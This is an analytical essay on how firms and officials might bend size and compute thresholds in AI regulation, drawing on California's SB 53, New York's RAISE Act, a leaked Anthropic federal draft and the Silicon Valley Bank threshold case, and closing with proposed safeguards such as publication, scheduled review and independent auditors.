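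Another economist, George Stigler, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keep out new competitors. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States where farmers had more trucks tended to allow heavier loads.

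Regulators also depend on firms for information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 relies on the frontier companies because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". These companies write their own safety frameworks and measure their own compute. An official who wants to know whether a duty is practical will usually have to ask a company that would prefer to avoid that duty.

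AI differs from Olson's model because the leading developers are fierce rivals that often lobby against one another, and because the public is better organised than the model assumes. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, and dozens of others supported it.

Firms and officials can bend a threshold rule in four ways:

- covered firms can soften the duties and leave the threshold alone;
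- covered firms can push the threshold down, so that smaller rivals bear the same costs;
- firms outside the rule can push the threshold up to stay out;
- officials can use the rule to reward or punish particular firms.

Before any of the three state laws passed, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) about how regulatory capture might happen in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. When discussing the methods companies might use, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and 10 influence over academics. The interviews record what informed people feared in 2024, but they don't show how often these methods succeed.

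### What the companies asked for

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, California's failed 2024 AI bill, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The companies divided over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI warned legislators that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). CEQA is a 1970 environmental law that many Californians blame for the state's housing shortage. The list of supporters and opponents kept by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not name Google or Meta. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members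 include both, joined the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet in opposing the bill unless legislators amended it.

By 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal AI rules, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's blueprint called for a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. In August OpenAI also asked California for more regulation after its own security incidents, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

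Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI executives also backed an election fund of more than $100 million in 2025 to oppose AI regulation. Ordinary lobbying costs much less. Anthropic spent $910,000 on it in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's amount, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic*.

### Softening the duties

This worry has the strongest support in the record. Between the summer of 2025 and the final vote on SB 53, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and let companies withhold their assessments of internal risks from the public. The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act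 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, and the amended version cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

The industry did not get everything it wanted. The trade associations had asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and SB 53 does not allow that. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Commission to weaken that code. SB 53 lets state officials accept federal rules as a substitute only if those rules are at least as strict.

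Other states have also limited the damage. Illinois enacted an independent audit requirement like the one California had dropped. A federal law that overrides state laws would remove this check, so its details matter more than those of any state law.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require independent evaluators to assess the most powerful models, but developers could pay them, and the evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, while the bill would override the laws of California, New York and Illinois. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department's judgment. But the draft went further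 than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of models that escape control or automate AI research.

Anthropic's published proposals are stronger than the leaked draft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators, and that Congress override state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's framework. After the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's passage on state law, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The episode shows that a company can sincerely want regulation and still draft a version that suits it.

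Covered firms can also soften an executive order, and more quickly than they can a statute. President Trump was due to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns. The draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the version Trump signed, Executive Order 14409, allowed 30.

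In an assessment published by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period "a minor win for the tech industry" and noted that the order was otherwise much the same. The review was voluntary in both versions, so the change was smaller than it looks from the figures. A shorter period is not necessarily worse for the public, since a long one delays the defensive use of a new model. But the government did not publicly explain why 30 days was enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had changed their minds about the testing or given in to the companies.

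### Burdening smaller rivals

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $100 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. A large developer might therefore welcome a duty that its smaller competitors can hardly afford.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, first accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, when he was still at the White House. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Dario Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for firms with under $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it (*A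 statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025).

That is good evidence against the charge as it applies to SB 53, because a company that wanted to burden start-ups would not ask legislators to exempt them. Anthropic did have something to gain from the bill, since it already published a safety framework and a legal duty would stop its large rivals from saving money by doing less. Anthropic warned in its letter of support that without a law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

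Sacks renewed the accusation on 17 October 2026, the day after Politico published Anthropic's draft. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He objected mainly that the draft defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. On 30 November he repeated that the threshold was about 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

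He is right that the threshold is low. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Epoch AI counted 12 developers above that level in mid-2025, and many more will probably follow. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most start-ups build products on models that other companies trained and use far less than 10^25 FLOP.

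The effect on a start-up also depends on what it would have to do. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft has two tiers of developer and a $500 million revenue test. In Rijo's summary, the safety plans and outside evaluations are for the biggest laboratories. Anthropic's published framework is clearer. Its rules would apply only above 10^25 FLOP, and only to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A start-up that trained a $14 million model would have no obligations under that framework.

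Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the draft's critics that weekend in a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas as a bill. He defended the draft's "risk threshold" as taken directly from California law, but he was referring to the amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe. That does not answer Sacks's complaint about compute, since California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the draft's. Anthropic could settle the matter by adding the revenue or spending test from its framework to the definition of a covered developer.

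Sacks has interests of his own, because venture capitalists profit when start-ups avoid costs. He would rather rely on product liability than on official approval of new models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Whether 10^25 is a sensible threshold does not depend on either man's motive.

The trade associations made the clearest attempt to extend SB 53 to smaller developers. They argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful models. The argument has merit, and the California Report had made it too. But it also suited associations whose members include the largest technology companies. Covering small developers would have spread the burden and created more opponents, who might have defeated the bill.

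### Staying outside the rule

Firms below a threshold, or about to cross it, have the opposite interest. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The public record doesn't show which companies had revenue between that figure and the final $500 million, or whether any asked for the increase.

Lobbying by a firm outside the strictest rules is better documented in Europe. In late 2023, while EU negotiators were debating the AI Act, the French start-up Mistral lobbied against binding duties for foundation models. One of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. France, Germany and Italy then proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final act kept binding duties, but the strictest began at 10^25 FLOP of training compute,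 which no Mistral model is thought to have reached at the time. Mistral's campaign may have influenced that figure, although Epoch AI's estimates suggest that negotiators simply set it just below GPT-4's training compute.

### The $50 billion line for American banks

Banking provides the best documented case of companies lobbying to move a size threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which imposed stricter rules on banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to hold more cash or easily sold assets, undergo regular stress tests (simulations of a severe recession) and plan for their own collapse. Congress did not adjust the $50 billion threshold for inflation or growth.

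Regional banks wanted a higher threshold. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise it. SVB had about $40 billion in assets and was growing towards the threshold, and Becker argued that the bank posed no risk to the financial system. The banks had a reasonable case, because Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor then in charge of bank supervision, had suggested $100 billion in 2014.

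In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. It let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for groups with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 the Fed chose to relax many of those rules too. SVB then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

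The Federal Reserve published a review that April, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to manage basic risks. It found that the Fed's supervisors had not understood how serious the problems were and had been slow to make the bank fix the ones they found. It also blamed the 2019 rules and a shift towards gentler supervision. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. It would also have faced a stress test before 2024, when its first was due.

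Critics disputed how much the threshold mattered. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that the review was the work of one board member, and she blamed the failure on bad management and weak supervision. Supervisors already had reason to act, since SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed. An earlier stress test might have missed the problem, because the Fed's 2022 scenario assumed that interest rates would fall.

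Raising the threshold removed requirements that would probably have exposed SVB's shortage of liquid assets months earlier, but nobody can show that the bank would have survived with them in place. The case is troubling for AI laws because SVB asked for the exemption, then grew to more than five times its size and failed while still below the new threshold. Its chief executive may have been sincere in calling the bank low-risk in 2015, but the exemption remained after the bank had changed.

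### Rewards and punishments

Officials can also bend a rule without any company asking them to. The clearest examples are the Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off from military contractors and the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models. The evidence that officials meant to punish the company is mixed, but they clearly have the opportunity to do so when they can restrict one company under a standard that nobody else can read.

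Such treatment can also influence legislation. Hashim thought the leaked draft clearly came from a company protecting itself after the executive branch had targeted it. The protections it proposed, such as a court hearing before any model is blocked, would apply to every developer, including a reckless one. Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to use an emergency power first and face a challenge in court afterwards, because some AI accidents might be irreversible.

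### Policy authors who join laboratories

Carnegie's November 2026 report discusses, among other things, which companies SB 53 should cover. It discloses where its 18 writers and advisers now work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports. Two others now work for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

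Cuéllar also helped lead the working group whose 2025 report shaped SB 53, and Ball co-wrote the main argument for entity thresholds. Fei-Fei Li, another of the group's leaders, runs a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. These connections do not prove that anyone slanted the advice, and the working group warned against thresholds based on company size even though a revenue test would exempt most start-ups. Still, people who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to annoy it, and if they disclose the job only after moving, readers learn of it too late to consider it when judging their advice. Governments could require people who draft thresholds to wait a year or two before joining a covered firm, although that might discourage the few experts who understand the subject from helping.

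### Which thresholds are easiest to bend?

| Threshold | What a lobbyist would try to change | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The figure, or what counts towards it | Yes for the figure; less easily for the counting rules |
| Revenue or spending | The figure, or the definition of an affiliate | Yes, and they can often tell which firms gain |
| Measured capability | The choice of tests, the pass mark or the model used for comparison | Only specialists, unless the regulator explains each change |
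| Designation | The decision about one firm | Only if officials publish their reasons |

The American compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP has stayed the same through several rounds of lobbying, while California and New York both changed their financial tests. A company can more easily ask for a new revenue figure than a new compute figure, because it knows exactly which revenue figure would exempt it. But compute rules can still change without the threshold moving. When New York rewrote the RAISE Act, it dropped a clause on distilled models, which attracted much less attention than a new compute figure would have.

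Capability tests are open to a different kind of influence. Developers know the most about testing, so they will help write the tests, and few journalists or legislators could tell whether a new pass mark was too lenient. A capability threshold is the most accurate kind in principle, but it is also the easiest for insiders to influence without being noticed. Designation is the most exposed of the four, because a company can bargain directly with the officials who decide whether to designate it.

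### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is publication. Regulators should publish proposed thresholds, the companies' comments on them and the reasons for the final choice. Anthropic's draft circulated privately until it leaked, and within days the company promised to revise it. Publishing reasons does not guarantee good decisions, since the Fed explained its 2019 rules and adopted them anyway. But the explanation made it possible to compare what the Fed expected with what happened at SVB.

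A scheduled review reduces the pressure for sudden changes. Congress had fixed the $50 billion line for banks permanently, so it became outdated, and legislators then raised it fivefold in one step. Smaller regular adjustments might have avoided that. ARI's blueprint would require the regulator to review its compute line on a fixed cycle and to keep safety standards at least as high as in the previous cycle. The FRONTIER Act's review can only raise the thresholds, so companies near the line would have a reason to lobby every two years with no risk that the regulator would lower it.

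Outside auditors help only if the audited company does not control them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports that worry. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois requires its auditors to have no financial interest in the developer, but ARI would go further by having the government do all the examinations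 at first. If private auditors later took over most of them, the government would assign one of the two auditors for each type of risk.

A sunset date makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. ARI proposes nine years, which would stop an outdated threshold from lasting indefinitely. But a sunset also helps the covered firms, because they only have to block the renewal, and blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one. If Olson is right, a few firms with large stakes would be good at it. The danger of a lapse is greatest if the federal law has overridden state laws that do not come back when it expires. Congress could reduce that danger by stating that the state laws would then apply again, so the firms would gain little from blocking renewal.
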